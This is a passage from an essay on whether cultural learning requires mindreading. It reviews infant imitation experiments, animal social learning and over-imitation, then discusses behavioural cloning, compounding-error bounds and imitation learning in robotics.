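People in West Africa scrape, grate, wash and boil cassava to remove its cyanide. A child watching cannot see which steps make it safe to eat, and thinking about what the cook wants would not help much. Csibra and Gergely built their theory of natural pedagogy around practices like this. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017), the theory holds that teaching evolved because human practices had become too opaque to learn by watching. Teachers show which parts are new and relevant, and children are prepared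 to learn quickly from what someone demonstrates for them.

Babies respond to simple signals: direct eye contact, the sing-song voice that adults use with them, and adults' reactions to what they do. If a woman catches a boy's eye, says "look" and twists a lid, he can take the twist as the way to open jars. Her signals show him which part of the action is important, so he doesn't have to work it out by grasping her intention, as he would in Tomasello's account.

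Strickland and Jacob cite the same sensitivity in babies as evidence for mindreading, since they think a signal teaches nothing unless the baby recognizes an intention to inform. But if eye contact just makes babies attend to whatever comes next and treat it as generally true, they will learn the lesson without any idea of what the adult intends. This explanation is simpler, and babies' response to the signals is compatible with both.

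A good human teacher probably needs to read minds, even if the learner doesn't. Ants lead their nestmates to food and meerkats bring prey to their pups, but animals seem to teach only in situations their species has long faced. A person can teach a technique invented last week, notice that a pupil has misunderstood it, and explain it differently. A machine that doesn't model people's minds might therefore learn well from them, because they model what it knows, but still be a bad teacher.

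Caldwell and colleagues tested how much a responsive teacher adds. They gave 115 students one of four knots to tie, two easy and two hard. Some students got a finished knot and a picture of it, others also got pictures of every step, and a third group also had a partner who had already mastered the knot. With only the finished knot, students averaged 4.78 and 5 out of 5 on the easy knots but 2.67 and 3.33 on the hard ones. A teacher helped with the hard knots but not the easy ones. But the pictures showed string without hands, so only the students with partners could watch someone tie. They may have benefited from seeing the movements rather than from a teacher who understood their mistakes.

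### Paper aeroplanes and other chains

In a transmission chain, each participant learns from those who came before, which reproduces the ratchet on a small scale. In the best-known example, Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, organized 700 people into 70 chains of ten and asked them to build paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible. Depending on the condition, participants could watch earlier members build, inspect their finished planes, or be taught by them. Any one of these sources was enough for performance to improve along the chain, so improvement did not require imitation or teaching, although Tomasello had argued that the ratchet depends on imitation.

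Finished objects can also preserve a design well. Caldwell, Schillinger and colleagues showed 80 adults towers made of spaghetti and modelling clay, or photographs of them. Participants copied the design closely, even when it was poor for the stated goal of building as high as possible.

Paper aeroplanes are an easy case, though. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, point out that most people have made them before and that the creases show where to fold. In a less familiar task, people built devices from clay and reeds to hold up weights, and designs improved only when people could watch others build. But those who saw only finished devices did not know how well each had worked. Zwirner and Thornton's own participants made baskets for carrying rice, and their designs improved even when they saw only earlier baskets, though teaching made the baskets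 more robust. Stone tools seem to be harder. Chains of toolmakers preserved the skill better when they could teach and talk, but that experiment measured how much of the skill was lost, not whether it improved.

None of these experiments prevented mindreading. The aeroplane builders were adults who could look at a fold and wonder what its maker was trying to do, and the experimenters had told everyone the goal. The chains show that culture can accumulate when people cannot watch or talk to one another, but not that it can do so when they cannot attribute mental states.

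In other chains, people have not needed to understand why a solution works. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), people can keep improving a technology that they misunderstand, so long as they copy the solutions that succeed. A learner can often see success, as with a canoe that is still afloat. When success isn't visible, it would help to know who is knowledgeable. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson suggest that theory of mind may have made cumulative culture possible by helping people decide whom to copy and when not to copy.

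The ability to learn a culture also does not guarantee the ability to improve it. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, eight chains of ten children built towers from plasticine and sticks after seeing the previous two towers, but improvements did not accumulate. A machine might likewise learn human culture without adding to it.

### Potato-washing monkeys and box-opening bees

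Animals let us study culture in learners that read minds less than humans do, or perhaps not at all. In 1953, a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. Other monkeys took it up, and within a decade the practice included washing potatoes in seawater between bites. Tomasello and colleagues do not think the monkeys imitated her. The monkeys probably followed others into the water while holding potatoes and discovered washing for themselves. After more than four years, barely half the group had learned it. A habit can therefore last and change without imitation, but any of these monkeys might have invented potato washing alone.

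Human culture includes much that no individual could invent alone, so experimenters have looked for animals that can learn things they could not discover alone. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, trained a bee to open a box in one of two ways and put it in a colony. Its method spread, and most bees kept using it even after they discovered the other. But some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened the box, so opening it was not beyond what a bee could discover alone.

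*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) used a harder box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, with no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered sugar water. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and never opened one. Even the demonstrators learned the first step only because the experimenters temporarily put a reward under the blue tab.

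Bridges, Royka and colleagues then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for up to 13.3 hours each. Five learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step. All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately did not learn to open it. The successful bees also spent longer close behind their demonstrators, an average of 1,153 seconds compared with 623 for the others, but with so few bees that difference could be due to chance.

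This counts against the idea that only a mindreader can learn from others what it could not discover alone. A bee may need only to follow another bee closely enough to make the same movements, though the experiment did not test what the bees represented. It also did not test whether bees can produce a ratchet. Humans devised the two-step technique, the bees learned it in pairs, and no bee improved on it.

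### What children learn before they understand beliefs

Infants copy people years before they pass the standard false-belief task, which suggests that copying does not require attributing beliefs. By the time children pass the task, they have also learned to talk, eat with the local utensils and follow many household rules, so the same argument applies to much of culture.

This argument refutes the claim that all cultural learning needs level 3. It does not refute Tomasello's weaker theory, which dates imitative learning to nine months and requires attributing beliefs only for instructed learning, some three years later. That theory allows children to learn a good deal from adults before the age of four, including much of a language. So if three-year-olds really do not attribute beliefs, a machine allowed to attribute goals but not beliefs would still have at least the means of learning that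 a three-year-old has.

After that age, attributing mental states may be useful but not necessary. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021), 280 children aged three to seven watched an adult count, tap and shuffle some stickers before dividing them between two baskets. Children who were better at attributing mental states copied fewer of the irrelevant actions, while children with higher general cognitive ability copied more. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that understanding minds helps children choose what to copy.

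The usual reply to the timing argument is that belief attribution starts in infancy. Some of the evidence for this comes from experiments that track where children look. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) recorded where 25-month-olds looked while a person prepared to reach through one of two windows for a ball. Most of the 20 children looked towards the window that matched the person's false belief about where the ball was. Earlier work had reported signs of the same understanding in 15-month-olds.

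These results have not replicated well. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to reproduce the looking result, the first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and the second, which was preregistered, with 78 children aged 25 months. Other laboratories have reported similar failures, some of them with adults, who certainly understand false beliefs. The method may therefore be at fault, in which case the failures are weak evidence about what toddlers understand.

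A large collaboration then tried an easier test. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether toddlers and adults look in different places depending on whether another person knows where something is. The 703 adults did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, though toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from a person's goal. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or had it but did not show it.

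*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) still provides some evidence that toddlers track beliefs. In the experiment, two agents each opened a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. If both agents had seen the toy move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box containing it. If neither had seen it move, they preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) warn that children could pass some of these tasks by tracking only who knows and who is ignorant. It is harder to explain this result that way, because ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer the agent who opened the old box. A toddler might still use the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without any idea of belief.

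Children probably learn much of their culture before they attribute beliefs, but the looking experiments are too unreliable to make this certain. The timing argument cannot show that children learn culture without attributing goals, because babies seem to understand goals at about the age when they begin to imitate.

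## Does copying a goal require attributing an intention?

Psychologists have tested whether imitation depends on understanding goals by showing infants actions that fail, look odd or include useless steps, then recording what the infants do with the same objects.

### Acts that infants never saw completed

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five unfamiliar objects: a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to lower into a cylinder, a plastic square with a hole to fit over a post, and a box with a sunken button to press with a stick.

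Ten children watched an adult perform each act three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he dropped the loop too far left, then too far right, then too low. He didn't frown or comment on his failures. Ten more saw him handle the objects for just as long without performing the acts or seeming to try, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

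Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it succeed (76%). The rate was 20% among children who had watched the adult handle the objects and 24% among those who had seen nothing. The children who saw failures took about five seconds on average, compared with four after a successful demonstration, so they were not finding the act by trial and error. They could have copied the failed attempts instead, since children of this age do copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten in the handling group copied at least one.

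Meltzoff then tested whether the movements alone suggested the act. Of 60 more children, half watched a person pull at the dumbbell and slip, and half watched a mechanical device do the same with two pairs of pincers. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the person and only 10% after seeing the device. In the first experiment, 20% had done so without any demonstration, so watching the device does not seem to have helped.

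Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not things, in terms of goals and intentions. The adult's misses did not get steadily closer to the target, so the children were not just extending a physical pattern. But Meltzoff was careful about the word "intentions", because he could not tell whether the children thought of the goal as belonging to the action ("this pulling is for getting it apart") or as a state of the adult's mind ("he means to get it apart"). The first requires only level 1 attribution, in which a goal is the outcome an action leads to.

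The comparison with the device is also inconclusive. It used one object, and the device looked nothing like a person. Infants can see goals in things other than humans, including the boxes and balls in Csibra and Gergely's work. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* describes studies in which infants as young as six and a half months identified the goals of humanoid robots. The children may have had too little reason to think the pincers' movements were aimed at anything.

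### What the objects suggest

Seeing a loop beside a prong suggests hanging one on the other, whatever an adult intends. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) argues that the failed attempts shown to children in Meltzoff's experiment strengthened such cues. When the adult tried and failed to put the beads in the cylinder, the beads touched its rim before falling, whereas when he merely handled them, they fell to one side. A child could learn from the failures that the beads and cylinder go together without thinking about the adult.

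Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of Meltzoff's objects and 40 infants aged about 19 months, adding a condition in which infants saw no attempt. In that condition, the experimenter showed them the objects, put up a screen, performed the act behind it, and lowered the screen to show the result. In a second experiment, with 40 infants aged about 17 months, one group saw the experimenter hold the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. The dumbbell has no parts to bring together, so the experimenter held it still. The table gives the share of trials in which infants produced the target act.

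| What the infants saw | Within 20 seconds, experiments 1 and 2 | As the first action, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full act | 76%, 70% | 60%, 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54%, 44% | 32%, 24% |
| Start and result only | 48%, 39% | 26%, 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested, 48% | not tested, 28% |
| Irrelevant handling | 25%, not tested | 12%, not tested |

Infants who saw failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants who saw only the result or only the parts held close together. Their first actions are even harder to reconcile with Meltzoff's interpretation. If they had worked out what the adult was trying to do, they should have done it straight away, but most did something else first. Huang and colleagues suspect that they found the act while exploring the objects.

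These results weaken Meltzoff's case without refuting it. With ten infants per group, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that two conditions are equally effective. In the first experiment, infants who saw only the result also did not do significantly better than those who saw irrelevant handling. The 54% after failed attempts is well below Meltzoff's 80% and the 72% that Bellagamba and Tomasello found in 1999, so the attempts may have been less clear. Someone holding a loop just in front of a prong looks very much like someone about to hang it there, so this condition may have suggested a goal as well as a fit between two objects.

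Huang and colleagues do not deny that reading intentions helps infants to imitate in everyday life. Other work suggests that knowing the goal, at least, helps. According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to retrieve an out-of-reach object with a tool if the adult first showed her goal. But an adult who stretches towards a toy shows which outcome matters, and the infant could use that information without attributing a mental state to her.

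### The lamp and the blanket

Infants also copy actions that work but are needlessly awkward. In 1988, Meltzoff had an adult switch on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with his forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had seen this used their own heads, although using their hands would have been easier. No infant in the control group did so.

Gergely, Bekkering and Kiràly (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head instead might have some advantage. In their version, the adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. For some infants she left her hands free, and for others she held the blanket closed with both hands. When her hands were free, 69% of infants copied the head touch, but when they were busy only 21% did.

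*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier report of the experiment, lists small groups of 13 and 14 infants. All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands. Those who did not copy the head touch may still have remembered it. More than half of those in the busy-hands group pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, and then used their hands.

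Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants copy an odd action only if they judge it the most rational way to reach the goal. Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a simpler explanation based on motor ease. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. An infant who leans over to touch a lamp with its head needs its hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had them on the table, so her posture matched a movement that the infant could make. Paulus and colleagues found that infants often copied an adult whose hands were busy but rested on two balls on the table, and rarely copied one who held her free hands in the air. When they mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without leaning on their hands, the difference between free and busy hands disappeared. Buttelmann and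 Zmyj (2012) object in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations also fit these results.

An alternative explanation is that the sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket is strange enough to distract infants, so they may take in less of what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested this with 58 infants. They found the usual difference, with 71% copying the adult when her hands were free and 29% when they were busy. But when the adult had already worn the blanket during five minutes of play, 73% copied her, although her hands were still busy. These infants had had more time than the others to see that she couldn't use her hands, so on the rational account they should have copied her less. The result is also hard to explain on the motor account,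 because her posture did not match theirs. In another condition, the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces were on the table, and 53% copied her, which was not significantly different from either of the usual conditions.

Several laboratories have reproduced the original difference, but Heimann and colleagues did not. Of their 63 children, 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. But the adult in their study did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were under a blanket. Heimann and colleagues also cite a study in which 12-month-olds copied selectively only if the adult's hands were visibly tied down. The effect occurs in some settings, but small changes can remove it, and none of the three explanations accounts for every result.

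### Efficiency without intentions

Even if infants do copy rationally, they need not attribute intentions. Csibra and Gergely's efficiency rule, which they call the teleological stance, relates an action, an outcome and the constraints of the situation. An observer who knows any two of these can work out the third without supposing that anyone has the outcome in mind.

In one series of studies, experimenters showed infants a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a larger circle, again and again until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took a straight path, but six-month-olds did not. Novelty does not explain the difference, because the straight path was the one they had never seen.

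Some made-up numbers show how the same reasoning would apply to the lamp. Suppose we rate each action by its effort and discomfort, with pressing the lamp by hand rated 1 and touching it with the head rated 3. A woman holding a blanket closed would have to let go and get cold to use her hand, so for her that action is rated 5, and using her head is easier. The infant has no blanket, so pressing the lamp by hand is easier for it. It should therefore adopt the outcome but not the method.

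If the woman's hands are free, she spends 3 units of effort on something she could have done with 1. The infant can make sense of this only by revising its view of the situation or the outcome. The lamp may respond better to heads than to hands, or the outcome may be to light the lamp with the head rather than just to light it. Either way, the infant has a reason to copy the head touch, and the calculation uses only actions, effort and states of the world.

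Selective copying can therefore work at level 1. The infant must notice that the woman's options differ from its own, but it need not notice any difference in beliefs or tastes. Nobody in the experiment was mistaken, so the infant can make sense of what she did without keeping a record of her beliefs.

Two of the original experimenters later criticized their own explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that no result could disprove it, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rationality. It also left unclear why infants with free hands would copy an action that was plainly worse for them. In the researchers' tests, pressing by hand always lit the lamp, while only about two-thirds of the infants who tried the head touch lit it that way.

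Their revised account adds natural pedagogy, the theory that infants treat what an adult deliberately shows them as worth learning. In a test with 69 infants, the infants copied selectively when the adult had made eye contact and addressed them, but not when they had only watched her from a play area two metres away, although they looked at her for about as long. In a further experiment, the adult stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, so it stayed dark, and infants copied her much less. Infants still copied a successful head touch after she had left the room, which makes it less likely that they did it to please her.

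Király and colleagues also found that only three of the 28 infants who copied the head touch used their foreheads. Others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, and some only brought their heads close to the lamp. The infants seem to have learned "head on lamp" as an outcome and reached it in their own ways, which is closer to emulation than to exact copying.

### Why copy a useless step?

On the teleological stance, an observer should drop a step that visibly does nothing. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed that chimpanzees tended to drop such steps when a puzzle box was transparent, while children kept copying them. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* cautions that such experiments usually record whether an observer includes a step, with little attention to whether the observer copies the form of the movement.

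Children over-imitate even when it is to their disadvantage. *The role of parietal cortex in overimitation* describes a procedure from this line of research, which includes work by Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007). An adult takes a toy out of a puzzle box and adds irrelevant steps, such as stroking the box with a feather. The experimenter tells the child to get the toy out as fast as possible, and the child still strokes the box. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times.

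*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschool children do, which suggests that immaturity doesn't explain the copying. People also don't do it only to satisfy an experimenter. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. Someone posing as a visitor opened it using some useless steps, without demonstrating it to anyone. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every useless step.

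Observers who copy useless steps may be attributing fewer mental states to the demonstrator. An observer who registers only movements has no basis for leaving any out. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that perceiving the intention behind an action makes people copy it less precisely. This fits Baimel and colleagues' finding that children who were better at attributing mental states copied fewer irrelevant actions.

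But a child may also copy a useless step because an adult took it on purpose. The child may reason that the adult knows what she is doing, so stroking the box with a feather must be good for something. Lyons and colleagues proposed that children who see an adult deliberately operate a new object automatically treat all her deliberate actions as causes of the result, even those that plainly aren't. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls this kind of explanation causal confusion. On this account, the child has to tell deliberate actions from accidents, but doesn't have to think about what the adult knows or why she acted.

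Causal confusion cannot be the whole explanation. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ben Kenward in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. Kenward interpreted the children as treating the steps as norms, the way the task ought to be done. A child who thinks this way needs some idea of what people expect, which goes beyond the goal of a single action.

Over-imitation by itself is a poor measure of mental-state attribution, since an observer who attributes no mental states and one who trusts the demonstrator's reasons can both copy every step. A more informative test would change the apparent reasons and keep the movements the same. If a woman knocks a box with her elbow and says "oops", an observer who copies only movements should copy the knock, while one who cares about purpose should leave it out. Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello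 found in 1998 that infants aged 14 to 18 months treat intentional and accidental actions differently when they imitate. But an infant could learn to ignore a movement followed by "oops" without attributing an intention.

Comparing studies is also risky. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (2026) argues that tasks and scoring vary too much for researchers to establish which mechanisms are stable and which depend on the setting.

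### Matching a seen movement to one's own

A child who wants to copy a movement also has to know which muscles to use. When a boy copies a woman putting her hand on a lid, he can compare the sight of his hand with the sight of hers. But if he copies her frown, he sees her face and only feels his own, and the sight and the feeling have nothing obvious in common. He might solve this by grasping what she is trying to do and working out the movement from that.

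In Heyes's associative account, a child copies a frown using links between sights and motor commands, which he has learned from mirrors and from adults who copy him. Words can also connect the two, if people say "frown" both when he frowns and when he sees someone else do it. The links carry no information about why anyone frowns, so copying that depends only on them is level 0.

If the links come from experience, newborns should not be able to imitate. Meltzoff reported that they can, and took this as evidence of an innate tendency. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the results varied greatly, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. If newborns do imitate, some links are probably innate and Heyes's account is incomplete. Even so, an innate link, like a learned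 one, would not carry information about intentions.

The associative account explains how infants could copy the form of a movement, but in these experiments they often didn't copy it. If they had relied on such links alone, they should have missed the prong after seeing someone miss it, and touched the lamp with their foreheads. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, infants who had seen failed attempts started with a similar failure only 6% of the time. Infants must have used something besides these links to produce the outcome, whether knowledge of the objects or an inference about the goal.

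### What a machine would need

To copy movements as Heyes describes, a robot would need paired records of what a movement looks like and which motor commands produce it. It could collect them by watching itself move in a mirror. But a robot with only these records would drop the loop beside the prong, just as the adult did.

To hang the loop, the robot would have to arrive at an outcome it had never seen after watching three misses. Knowing how objects fit together might be enough. If the misses drew its attention to the loop and the prong, it could try a few combinations, as Huang and colleagues think their infants did. It could instead consider various outcomes and choose the one that the adult's movements would have been a sensible way to reach, roughly as goal-inference algorithms do. This second method would be more useful with an unfamiliar tool whose use isn't obvious. To ignore the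 pincers, the robot would also need to have learned which kinds of things move in ways that lead to results.

In the lamp experiment, a robot that reasons about efficiency needs separate descriptions of the demonstrator's situation and its own, including which actions are available in each. For example, a hand holding a blanket is not free to press a lamp. A much simpler robot could produce the same pattern if its attention were so limited that it missed the head touch when the blanket was unfamiliar. That robot would also match Beisert and colleagues' finding that infants copied more once they were used to the blanket.

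Over-imitation requires the simplest mechanism, since a robot that copies every step does it automatically. To drop useless steps as chimpanzees do, the robot would need a causal model of the box. Knowing when to distrust that model would be harder, because some steps that look useless, like the repeated washing of cassava, prevent poisoning. Attributing knowledge could help here, since an expert's odd step deserves more trust than a beginner's. But a record of whose methods had worked in the past would often work as well, and the robot could keep one without representing what anyone knows.

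## How far can a machine get by copying behaviour alone?

Copying every step of a demonstration, useful or not, is close to behavioural cloning, the most common way of teaching robots. Behavioural cloning treats imitation as the problem of predicting what the demonstrator did in a given situation.

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers a robot arm through a task, such as opening a jar, while the system records camera images and the robot's state. Each moment of the recording pairs what the robot's sensors registered with what the person made the arm do next. A neural network predicts the action from the sensor data, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the person's actual action. After many thousands of pairs, the network can control the arm by itself, and its predictions serve as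 the robot's policy.

Nothing in this procedure refers to what the person wanted or believed, so its design is at level 0.

### Why small errors grow

All the training pairs come from situations that the demonstrator got into. If the robot grips the lid a centimetre too far left, it is in a situation that no pair resembles, because the demonstrator never gripped the lid there. The robot's next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes it somewhere even less familiar.

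Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance per step that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator visits. Then:

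cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

For an error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100. The maximum possible cost over 100 steps is also 100, so a clone that failed at every step would still be within the bound. If errors did not compound, the expected extra cost would be only 100 × 0.01 = 1.

An error rate of 0.01 per step amounts to an average of one mistake in a 100-step run. In the worst case, that mistake always comes at the first step and the clone never recovers, so it spends all 100 steps off course. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, a clone that never recovers spends about 37 steps off course on average.

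Ross and colleagues proposed a correction, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε measures errors in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a person can correct a bad grip at a cost of 2, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to about 2. If a slip smashes the jar, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

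DAgger doesn't require the learner to model the demonstrator either. A learner that understood what the woman was doing might work out for itself how she would correct a bad grip. A DAgger learner has to ask her, which takes up her time, but it gets the same information.

### Do errors have to compound?

The square in the classical bound made cloning look unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the square can be avoided without asking the demonstrator anything. Their method trains the network with the logarithmic loss, already standard for language models. If the network gave probability p to the demonstrator's action, the penalty is log(1/p), which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The penalties for a whole demonstration add up to a measure of how improbable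 the entire run was under the network, so training fits whole runs as well as single steps.

The proof uses the fact that the clone and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whichever is in control, and the clone's expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the largest total reward at stake in a run. With n demonstrations, the chance of a disagreement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long the task is. If only the final result counts, such as whether the jar is open, the loss does not grow with the length of the task. If every step counts, the loss grows in proportion to the length, not its square. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the clone's loss as a share of the reward.

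The classical bound still holds. It starts from a given error per step, while the newer result starts from a given number of demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues' result for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation has two other main conditions. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy and must use the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no method of querying the demonstrator does better in general than copying alone. If the demonstrator's actions vary and every step counts, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the task's length.

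People who teach robots often break these conditions. Joint angles vary continuously, for example, so a clone can never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and small disturbances die out by themselves. More complex policies can avoid this, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. The robot may also see less than the person does. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that a learner's inability to represent the expert's policy contributes more to compounding errors than a shortage of data.

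Demonstrators who make mistakes are especially hard to learn from by copying. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator who takes a stray action a fraction η of the time, and a learner that must do as well as the demonstrator would without the stray actions. The number of recorded demonstrations the learner needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η) raised to the power T, where T is the number of steps in the task. Over 100 steps, that multiplies the number by about 2.7 if 1% of actions are stray, and by about 38,000 if 10% are. This holds even when the learner knows exactly how often and in what way the demonstrator errs. A learner that can query the demonstrator in situations of its own needs far fewer, because the number then grows only polynomially with T.

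The infants in Meltzoff's study faced a similar problem, since they had to infer from an adult's failed attempts what he would have done without the slips. But Sriraman and colleagues' limit applies to every method that works only from recorded runs, so inferring the demonstrator's goal would help only if it added an assumption, such as that people usually pursue their goals efficiently.

### What the demonstrator remembers

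Suppose a woman waits three seconds for hot water to loosen a lid before she twists it. The camera image is the same after one second as after three. She can tell when to twist because she has been counting, but a robot that uses only the latest image cannot.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that such hidden memories explain why cloned policies often succeed more when they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using new observations. Many policies do this, although it makes the robot slower to react. The usual explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound.

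To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies to imitate two kinds of automated demonstrator, one that acted only on the current situation and one that also used the past. The policies saw only the last two images. Robots trained on the first kind generally did best when they looked again after every action. Taking more actions before looking again helped mainly robots trained on the second kind. In a furniture-assembly task, the kind of demonstrator mattered much more than measures against compounding errors. When the policies received a long enough history, taking more actions between looks no longer helped.

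A clone can therefore make up for some of what it doesn't know about the demonstrator's mind by keeping a longer record of what happened. It might learn to use the record to estimate how long she has been waiting, or which of two jars she means to open first. A variable that tracked her intention would be an implicit attribution of a mental state.

### Cloning in robotics in 2025 and 2026

Despite the warnings from theory, cloning is the usual starting point for general-purpose robots. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, call it the dominant paradigm for training robots that handle many kinds of objects and tasks. In blind, randomized trials, Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that cloned policies trained on many tasks were more successful and robust than those trained on one, and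 could learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

Robots trained to copy demonstrations have trouble with precision and reliability, and developers increasingly add practice. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a cloned policy for up to a few hours on each task, with a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure. Its success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and on some tasks the robot became faster than a person controlling it remotely. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combined demonstrations with human corrections and the robot's own experience. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failures, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

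The roboticist Kyle Vedder describes a similar division of labour in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder says robot laboratories are scaling up imitation and then refining it with methods based on DAgger, but people cannot keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder expects reinforcement learning in simulation to take over the refinement. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success, but a reward based on that decision gives the robot a standard other than the demonstrator's behaviour. The robot can therefore do better than the demonstrator without working out what the demonstrator was trying to do.

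Robots have also begun to learn new tasks from one example. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes systems from Skild and Generalist that take a demonstration as a prompt, much as a language model takes text, and carry out the task without further training. In another project, researchers taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with a single demonstration of each. A model usually has to be trained specifically to use demonstrations in this way, but it doesn't need a separate component for modelling minds. This weakens the claim that a robot without such a component would be useless in a kitchen where it sees each task only once. These systems may still attribute goals, however, because the network may have learned to do so during its earlier training.

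### Two lighter ways to copy

Cloning replaces a learner's own judgment with predictions of what someone else would do. A learner that also explores on its own can rely less on demonstrations, and psychologists have proposed two simple rules for how people might do this.

The first rule, decision biasing, changes only the learner's next choice. It mixes the learner's own policy with the demonstrator's choice, using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

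new probability = (1 − ω) × own probability + ω × demonstrator's choice

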